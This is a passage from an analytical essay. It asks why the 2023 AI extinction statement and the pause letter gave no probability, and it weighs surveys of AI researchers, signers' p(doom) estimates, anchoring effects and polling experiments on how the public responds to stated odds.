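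Grace's best evidence against bias from worried volunteers comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitations, and it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

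However, this does little to answer Dietterich. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may reflect what seems like a reasonable small number more than it reflects expertise. Grace acknowledged an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million after the researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". She doubted that this explained her results, arguing that somebody who meant a tiny chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that many respondents gave far higher numbers.

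Grace conceded that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. She defended the survey on the narrower ground that it disproved a common assumption that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. A rough survey is enough to show that, but not to estimate the risk from AI as reliably as the risk of a plane crash.

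### Later surveys

For the October 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The median answer was 5% for the extinction question and 10% for the loss-of-control question, both repeated from before, and 5% for a new version limited to the next hundred years. The median of 5% and mean of 16.2% mentioned earlier come from this survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

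At least on the broad question, AI researchers did not become more pessimistic after a year of prominent warnings. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all appeared in between. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

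The new results came out too late to affect the reception of either statement, but some journalists misreported them too. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* attributed that estimate to a majority of the researchers. IFLScience called 5% the mean, but it was the median, and the mean was about three times as high.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". By then, researchers at University College London had surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, without making a probability of extinction the headline. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of them said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal and 9% said the risks were greater. Grace put that survey's response rate at 4%, so the objection that the people who replied may be unusual applies even more strongly to it.

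These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts results. In its 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Campaigners have kept using the 2022 figure of 48%, sometimes more carefully. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the figure to "respondents" and uses the survey's own phrase, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

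### What the news reports included

Nobody seems to have counted how many reports on the two statements gave a probability, or whose it was. A small sample suggests that reporters did not consider one essential, at least for the extinction statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) contains no estimate from anyone. The opening paragraphs of five other early reports don't contain one either: Roose in The New York Times, DW, Bove (2023) in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, Zahn (2023) in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, and WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*. An estimate further down would have reached fewer readers. These six reports were not randomly selected and are too few to represent the coverage as a whole.

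These reporters cited the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war instead of odds, and it appears in the headlines of both Bove's and Zahn's articles. The Los Angeles Times listed some of the dangers the Center for AI Safety foresaw, such as chemical weapons designed by AI, and raised the possibility that executives were using fear as marketing. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer argued about the likelihood of extinction without a number to dispute. She dismissed the claim of an extinction risk and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the "real, existing risks".

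Other percentages in the coverage were easy to mistake for odds. BroBible reported that 36% of AI scientists in a survey believed AI could one day cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. That September, Fortune (2023) mentioned the pause letter alongside a poll from a Yale meeting of chief executives, almost half of whom said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Both figures are the share of people who thought a disaster possible, not the probability of one. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* quoted the extinction statement, which gave no probability.

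This makes 2023 a poor test of whether warnings need numbers. Both statements spread without giving a probability, but anyone who had read the essay by Harari and his colleagues, or heard it quoted, already had "half" and "10%" in mind when the statements appeared. Many signers were AI researchers, who might have had their own estimates.

In June, Rethink Priorities showed Americans the extinction statement with no odds attached, and a majority supported it. This is the best evidence that people don't need a number. Some of them had probably seen the survey figure by then, but it can't have persuaded very many, because two-thirds of the public still called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in the April poll, three weeks after the essay appeared.

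## Why could people who disagreed about the odds sign the same text?

Many signers of the extinction statement held widely different views of the odds. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published it, put his p(doom) at more than 80% in 2023. Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. Almost any probability in the statement would have kept at least one of them from signing.

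### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called this an incompletely theorised agreement. He argued that judges with opposed values decide cases together by settling on a result and a modest reason for it, leaving deeper theory aside. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some supporters believe people have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure species will yield a medicine, but they can all back the same law.

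The extinction statement fits this pattern only in part. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) was most interested in concrete results, such as who wins a lawsuit, and observed that lawyers who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. The Center for AI Safety instead moved to something more abstract, because the people it wanted to sign disagreed about particulars, such as which dangers mattered and what to do about them.

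Sunstein's lectures also describe people who agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. People who all believe murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Legislators who can't agree on how strict a regulation should be may still agree that it should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein noted that "people who were not parties to the agreement" then have to work out what the words require. The extinction statement's "a global priority" is a phrase of this sort. The pause letter is closer to a lawsuit, because it asks for a specific act that people could support for unrelated reasons.

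Sunstein's examples concern values, but the idea also applies to probabilities. Two people with very different estimates can accept the same conclusion, as long as the text doesn't mention the estimates.

### Five signers and three sentences

A simple model shows how leaving out a number can widen support. Each person has an estimate of the risk and a threshold, the lowest probability at which they would call it a global priority. They sign if their estimate is at or above their threshold.

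The table covers five invented people who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 90%, and assumes that all of their thresholds are below 0.5%. An organiser could offer them a sentence that calls the risk "a global priority", "at least 10%" or "about 10%". The table also multiplies each person's estimate by a world population of about 8 billion to give expected deaths.

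| Estimate | Expected deaths | "A global priority" | "At least 10%" | "About 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 million | signs | refuses | refuses |
| 2% | 160 million | signs | refuses | refuses |
| 10% | 800 million | signs | signs | signs |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | signs | signs | refuses |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | signs | signs | refuses |

The highest estimate is 180 times the lowest, but people at both ends could reasonably call the risk a "priority". Someone who puts the odds at 0.5% thinks it by far most likely that nobody dies. But the expected number of deaths is still 40 million, about the population of Canada, without counting any value they place on future generations. Someone else could think a 0.5% guess about an unprecedented event is too unreliable to multiply by anything. That person would have a higher threshold and might not sign.

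The threshold also depends on how much of the risk the work could remove. Suppose somebody calls a risk a global priority only if work on it would save at least a million lives in expectation. If that work could remove a share *r* of the risk, the threshold is 1 million ÷ (8 billion × *r*). When the work could remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.125% and all five people sign. When it could remove only a hundredth, the threshold rises to 1.25% and the person at 0.5% doesn't sign. At a thousandth, the threshold is 12.5% and only the people at 20% and 90% sign.

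People also disagree about how much working on the problem would reduce the risk, so the person who gives the highest odds of extinction won't always be the most willing to sign. If the person at 90% thinks the work would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, it would save 720,000 lives in expectation, which is below the line. If the person at 0.5% thinks it would remove a tenth, it would save 4 million.

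The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also objects that a high p(doom) doesn't show whether someone thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks it can but won't. Only people with the second view have an obvious reason to campaign. The site warns that if readers assume everyone with a high figure is a fatalist, the figures could help bring about a disaster that people could have prevented.

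An organiser who wanted both a number and a long list of names could have chosen a very low minimum, such as "at least a 0.1% chance". All five invented people could sign that. But readers might mistake 0.1% for the signers' actual estimate, and the person at 90% might refuse to be associated with such a low figure.

It is hard to say how many signers the statement would have lost if it had put the risk at "at least 10%". About half or more of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the risk below 10%, so they could not honestly have signed that version. But the Center was recruiting among people who were already worried, so it would probably have lost a smaller share.

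### What the signers said about the odds

Several prominent signers have given figures in public. Most of the figures below come from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dario Amodei's comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 remark comes from Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's list of signers includes Hinton, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Shane Legg, Emad Mostaque and Hendrycks. According to the book's website, the other four people in the table also signed.

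| Signer | Year | Estimate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10% is "a not unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | 10% to 90% | p(doom), with no event specified |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
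| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI before 2100 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of the building of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
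| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50% | AI wipes everyone out, with no time limit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | More than 80% | p(doom), with no event specified |

If we take each person's figure at face value, nine of the ten could have signed "at least 10%", all but Legg, whose range starts at 5%. Only Hinton could have signed "about 10%", and that is based on what he said three years later. Among these people, the Center would therefore have lost far fewer signatures by stating a minimum than by stating a single estimate.

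But the figures are not all estimates of the same thing. Christiano more than doubled his estimate when he included any irreversible damage to humanity's future. His estimates and Legg's also assume that somebody builds very capable AI. Krakovna gave her figure when an interviewer asked about her own death, which AI could cause without killing everyone else. To put a number in the extinction statement, the Center would have needed agreement on an event, a deadline and a set of assumptions before anyone could argue about the percentage.

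The estimates also change. Hendrycks said his had been about 20% two years before it passed 80%. If he had published a statement in 2021 that said "about 20%", he could no longer have signed it himself by 2023. Hinton's answers range from 10% to more than 50% and haven't moved steadily in one direction. The book's website describes the figure above 50% as his personal estimate, so he may have been allowing for other people's opinions when he gave lower ones. At any of these estimates, either man could still sign a statement that called reducing the risk "a global priority".

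None of this shows what the signers believed on 30 May 2023, because the dates run from 2011 to 2026. The table also leaves out low estimates of the risk. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and its website collected comments from people who share at least some of that alarm. A signer who put the risk at 1% would have had less reason to announce it and been less likely to be quoted.

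Schneier is the best evidence that some signers thought extinction very unlikely, but he doesn't fit the model very well. He put the risk of extinction close to zero, so under the model he should have refused to sign. He explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought AI belonged "in the same bucket". Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", which a percentage beside it would probably have made him notice, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. So the list included people who read the sentence differently, as well as people who agreed on its meaning but disagreed about the odds.

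Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the other end. He had refused to sign the pause letter but did sign the sentence from the Center for AI Safety. He and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considered the sentence a severe understatement, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. A very worried person can still sign an understatement, since it is true as far as it goes, but the two would have considered "about 10%" false.

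Severin Field found a similar mixture among AI experts more widely. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and, despite the paper's title, reported no probabilities from them. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If both shares refer to the same respondents, at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100).

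A person can think that the loudest warnings exaggerate and still want colleagues to pay attention. The professional groups in Field's sample disagreed more about whether people overstate the risks than about whether researchers should be concerned. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the first question and respondents in industry averaged 3.6. On the second, the averages were 4.7 and 3.7. Field described two broad outlooks behind the answers. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people may be unable to control.

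Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and then asked for their opinions again. Their opinions changed very little. If that is typical, an organiser who required experts to agree about the danger before signing would have waited a long time. But the whole sample was small, and only 87 people continued past the readings. Field acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed also came from the fellowship programme in which he did the work.

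### The pause letter's reluctant signers

The signers of the pause letter disagreed about much more than the odds. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 answered; 21 spoke to them directly, and others filled in a form. A large majority had little hope of a pause and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

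Some signers hardly agreed with the letter at all. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, was more typical. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that its sentiment matched his own on average.

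Their reasons for signing had little to do with the probability of extinction. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market, and he also worried about more convincing phishing emails. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give the letter an impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing content and about the energy AI systems use. Others worried about jobs, propaganda or the power of a few companies.

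James Koppel, a software researcher, was among those who did fear extinction, and only he is quoted giving anything like a threshold. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. By that rule, the four invented people at 2%, 10%, 20% and 90% would all want to stop, and Koppel would not need to know which of them was right. He told the students that the letter had aimed to get as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground".

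These interviews support the idea that people sign for different reasons, but they also cast some doubt on the claim that a number would have driven signers away. Vardi signed a letter despite rejecting almost every line of it, so one more line with a percentage might not have stopped him. Signers of a long letter seem to judge it as a whole. The extinction statement is a single sentence, and a figure would have been a large part of what signers were endorsing, so omitting it probably mattered more there than in the pause letter.

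Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the bias in their sample. Their interviews with signers couldn't show why others read the letter and refused, or whether a probability, or the lack of one, affected that decision. The signers who replied may also have differed from the roughly three-quarters who didn't, and the extra emails to MIT tilted the sample towards one university. Neither questionnaire asked for a probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check how far apart the respondents' estimates were.

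### Why the organisers kept it short

Hendrycks said the extinction statement was short so that people who disagreed about risks and remedies could all sign it. He told Roose that pushing for a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. His stated reason wasn't about probabilities, and the Center's introduction to the statement didn't mention odds.

No organiser of either text seems to have explained publicly why their text lacks a probability. Hendrycks was willing to share his own figure, so he had no objection in principle to giving one. He may have seen that a number would split the signers, or the question may never have come up, so it would be wrong to cite the extinction statement as a deliberate experiment in leaving numbers out.

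A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, argued that saying little was essential to getting such a broad list of signatories, because every addition makes it more likely that someone whose name you want will disagree. The commenter had helped organise an earlier petition asking The New York Times not to reveal the identity of a blogger known as Scott Alexander. The organisers kept the petition to that one request, without taking up any wider quarrel with the newspaper or endorsing the blogger's writing. According to the commenter, more high-profile people signed as a result.

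### What the signatures can tell a reader

A sentence that fits almost any estimate gives readers very little information about the size of the risk. The five invented signers' estimates average 24.5%, but five people who all thought the risk was 0.5% could have signed the same sentence, and a reader who saw only the names could not tell the two groups apart. Another LessWrong commenter complained that the statement stopped just short of acknowledging "nontrivial probability" of extinction.

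The vagueness also lets other people decide what the signers meant, as Rishi Sunak did in his speech. The Center for AI Safety announced in its press release that the coalition had established extinction from AI as "one of the world's most important problems", but Schneier thought he had endorsed something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Sunstein's "reasonable" and "margin of safety" have the same weakness, because the people who apply the words can make them strict or lax.

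The Center could have kept the sentence and asked signers separately for their estimates. A reader in the LessWrong thread suggested something similar, a spreadsheet of specific dangers that each signer would rate by probability. This would have shown how worried the signers were, and about what. But press coverage might then have focused on their disagreement, with headlines about experts whose estimates ranged from 1% to 90%, and some people would surely have declined to fill in the spreadsheet.

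Besides the size of the risk, many researchers wanted to know whether they could talk about extinction without looking foolish. Hendrycks told Roose that many people, even within AI, wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when in fact many had concerns that they expressed only in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Colleagues could see from several hundred signatures that others shared their concerns, which they could not have learned from one leader's probability estimate.

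This signal had limits. On the day the statement was released, a LessWrong commenter wrote that none of the signers could deny having said that AI might cause extinction, then added that they could still back out or play down their part. Schneier did so within two days, but most did not. Another reader of the thread, who gives talks to charities, business leaders and government officials, later reported almost always including a slide with the statement and some of the signers' names.

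## What happens when people are shown a probability of AI catastrophe?

AI Impacts, whose surveys produced the figures that campaigners quoted in 2023, also ran the poll that comes closest to testing such a figure on the public. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace and Young (2024) polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each respondent estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the chance again. One argument was a control, which Grace and Young introduced as a reason to fear for humanity although it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

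The arguments barely changed people's estimates. In the main round, 65% of respondents kept the same estimate, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. The most persuasive arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as AI speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies. The argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive, which interested Grace because people constantly use it in public to justify their concern.

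That last place is weak evidence. If Grace and Young divided the main group evenly, about 45 people read each argument, and only about 16 of them would have changed their estimate. The music argument raised estimates more than the expert one did, and respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post suggested that respondents had simply found it a good argument about music. The results of an earlier test of essays about AI risk, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), were also too noisy to show that any of the essays was more persuasive than the others.

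Counterarguments seem to have made more difference. In the first round, Grace and Young printed short replies under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When they removed the replies in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

### How a 5% figure could lower an estimate

The expert argument included a probability. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the argument is that the median members of several expert groups often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader of the poll results quoted the same figure, but *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a copy of the list that Grace and Young (2024) posted, gives "0.4% to 5%". Both versions date from August 2024, a few weeks before the results came out, and it isn't clear which one respondents saw.

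The reader who quoted the 5% thought it explained the poor result. In this account, people first give a higher probability than they really believe, then shift towards the experts' number. That second step is anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen on the estimate that person then gives. A simple way to model it is a weighted average, where *w* is the weight a person gives to the expert figure:

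new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × expert figure

Suppose *w*, the weight a reader gives to the experts' estimate, is one-fifth. Someone who starts at 15%, the public's median in the Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023, ends at 13% after reading that experts say 5% (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5). Someone who starts at 1% ends at 1.8%. The table also includes a person who starts at 60% and an expert who says 50%.

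| First estimate | After reading "5%" | After reading "50%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 15% | 13% | 22% |
| 60% | 49% | 58% |

People who are shown a probability move their own estimates toward it. If everyone in the AI Impacts poll had started from its average of 24% and given the 5% figure a weight of one-fifth, their estimates would have fallen by almost four points. So a number that campaigners consider shockingly high can reassure an audience that had already guessed higher.

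Readers who are shown the typical expert's estimate of existential risk from AI may often find it lower than their own guess. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared registered American voters with AI experts and found that the voters considered these risks more likely than the experts did. Both groups rated them as less likely than economic or ethical risks but much more serious.

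The poll cannot confirm the anchoring explanation, mainly because Grace and Young didn't show anyone the expert argument without its figure. Unlike the other arguments, it also doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen, and it relies on experts whom people may not trust. Either difference could have made it weak.

Grace and Young published the raw data, so someone could check whether people who started below 5% raised their estimates and people who started above it lowered theirs. That pattern would prove little by itself, because people whose first answer happened to be unusually high or low tend to give a less extreme one the second time, even after reading an argument with no number in it. A more useful test would compare people who read the expert argument with people who had similar starting estimates and read something else, but about 45 readers per argument is too few for that.

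A LessWrong commenter independently suggested the same explanation and proposed a better test: showing respondents the opinions of named experts with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, with Yann LeCun for contrast. If people are anchoring, Hinton's figures should raise most respondents' estimates. But the test couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the person giving it unless the researchers also quoted Hinton's warning without a percentage.

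A lower estimate also may not mean a less effective warning. A person who moves from 15% to 13% after learning that researchers take the danger seriously might be more willing to support regulation than before, because the first answer was a guess and the second has some authority behind it. Grace and Young did not ask about support for any policy, so their poll can't show whether this happens.

### Buttons, sliders and odds

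All of this assumes that people already have an estimate that a new number could change, and the way Grace and Young collected answers casts some doubt on that. Respondents gave their estimates by typing in a box, moving a slider or pressing a button marked with a range, and those who got buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young's explanation was that the "<1%" and "1-5%" buttons made small answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some of the changes in that group that look like persuasion must therefore come from imprecise use of the slider.

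The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about rare and distant events, found a much larger effect in an experiment by Karger and colleagues, the one Grace had to answer when she defended her surveys of AI researchers. The Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, compared with 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

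In a follow-up survey, researchers asked the same group of graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first gave ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier answer of 2%. This reduces the implied number of expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

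One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Institute's post about the tournament, called this very strong evidence of anchoring and thought it worked both ways, since a percentage question draws people into the range from 1 to 99. Another suspected that the examples mattered more than the odds format. The survey changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Researchers would have to give some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and others odds with everyday examples, such as a die landing on five. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's experts, who had mostly thought about the questions before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

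A reader of the same post offered an explanation. "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" feels like a high one, although they are equal, so someone who wants to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" will choose a far smaller probability when answering in odds. If so, "1 in 50" might sound worse in a warning than "2%". But the reader was relying on intuition, and the survey measured the numbers people give. People may respond differently to numbers they read.

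Questions answered in words have the same problem. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end the human race, without giving a deadline, and 44% said it was at least somewhat likely. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, with answer options worded differently, and estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years and 9% within 10. A newspaper could use any of these figures for a headline about how worried the public is.

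The public's estimates are evidently unstable enough for a number in a warning to shift them. A shift would therefore be easier to detect but weaker evidence that the number had a meaningful effect. To show that, an experimenter would need to find a change in something else, such as whether people sign a petition.

### Adding the pause letter to a question

YouGov first polled 20,810 adults about the pause shortly after the letter's release. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a halt and quoted the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support was 69%. Some people complained that the question was leading, so YouGov ran an experiment on 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April 2023. It randomly assigned them to a bare question about a six-month pause, the original wording, or the original wording followed by critics' claim that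 the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, experiment | No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, experiment | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, experiment | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |
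| Rethink Priorities | "Some" leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, and its figures fit that conclusion. With about 330 people in each group, chance could produce a seven-point gap between two versions, so the four-point gain from mentioning the letter may be due to chance. The original wording got 69% in one poll and 61% in the next, a bigger difference than any between the three versions. The second poll took place later, covered only citizens and asked the questions in a different order. The Rethink Priorities result comes from a separate sample of 2,444 adults, so its lower figure could also have several causes besides the more neutral wording.

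These questions gave the number of signers and the length of the pause, but described the danger only in words, without a probability. Still, the experiment suggests that the effect of a percentage would be hard to detect. If the entire pause letter, with its references to a thousand leaders and profound risks, raised support for its proposal by four points at most, adding a probability would probably raise it by less. A pollster would need about 2,400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting even a four-point difference.

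The critics' sentence made no visible difference either, whereas the counterarguments in the first AI Impacts round seem to have turned a rise into a fall. The two studies measured different things, and the AI Impacts round had only 40 participants. But a person's opinion about a policy is plausibly more settled than a percentage they have just made up.

Another result from the same YouGov poll hints that people become more concerned about extinction when a familiar cause is named. Early in the survey, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were that concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 46% about AI ending it. YouGov called the nuclear result a conjunction fallacy, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons has to fear extinction. AI Impacts suspected the same error when its more specific question got the higher median.

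### Articles, slogans and a lecture

People react more when they get a full article or video. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI risk, with 50 people per item, and asked them before and after how likely they thought extinction was. The average estimate rose in every group, by between about 4 and 11 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which demanded a worldwide shutdown of AI development, raised it the most. A Fox News video about the White House's response to such concerns and an item from The Economist each raised it by about eight points.

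These increases are several times larger than those in the AI Impacts poll. However, the Observatory had no control group, and people who have just watched a warning about AI can easily guess how the researchers expect their second answer to change. The Observatory compared the items by length and by how much people trusted the outlet, but not by whether they gave a probability. That comparison would not have isolated the effect of a number anyway, because the seven items also differed in author, format and publisher.

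In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later tested which messages would make people act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They then surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but reached fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

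This method forces a choice, so it ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how well any of them works alone. A warning about extinction could persuade many people and still come last because they cared more about their jobs. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so a single message can shift a theme's average. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to limit such effects by keeping the messages similar in length.

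They attribute the result partly to a tendency to avoid thoughts of death, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. A simpler explanation is that people respond to harms they can picture happening to themselves. Rethink Priorities had found something similar in its April 2023 poll. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry about AI in daily life than expecting extinction was.

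Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and persuasive tactics, but none of their comparisons isolates the effect of giving a probability. Their ranking suggests that the choice of theme matters a great deal. If so, a percentage could make a difference only within a theme that people already find remote. They draw a stronger conclusion, that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". The Observatory's results count against that, at least if engaging people includes changing what they believe.

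*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys that the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares gave to an audience at Harvard in March 2026. People answered before and after an hour in which Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and responded to Kestin's questions and objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The average probability they gave for extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher probability afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

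Kestin and Soares also asked how far people agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The study is rare in including both questions, which makes it possible to compare the answers. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% agreed with the statement while giving a probability under 40% (93 + 43 − 100). Because agreement was already 93% before Soares began, no argument, with or without a figure, could have increased it much.

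The average change combines very different responses from newcomers and people who knew the subject. The 15 people who had heard only a little about existential risk from AI raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. If a stated probability works like other new information, it should have much more effect on people who have never considered the question than on those who have, but the study did not test this.

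The Harvard survey had no control group either. Soares was the speaker and one of the researchers, which could have added to the pressure on the audience to report more alarm, though the answers were anonymous. The seven answer ranges may also have influenced the responses. Only one was below 5% and three were above 60%, which, by Young's reasoning about buttons, would make high answers seem normal.

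### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the same AI warning with or without a probability, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could show one group the extinction statement as it stands and three other groups the statement followed by "The signers put this risk at about X%", where X is 1, 10 or 50. They would then ask whether respondents agree with the statement, trust the signers, and would sign or share it. They would ask for respondents' own probability last, because asking earlier would prompt the group shown no number to think of one. Afterwards, they would have to tell respondents that the signers agreed on no such figure.

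The survey would need to test more than one probability, because a low figure could reassure people whom a high one would alarm. Four groups of 2,400 people, each shown a different version, would need 9,600 respondents in total. YouGov's first poll about the pause letter had more than twice that many.

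## What does research on other risks say about words and percentages?

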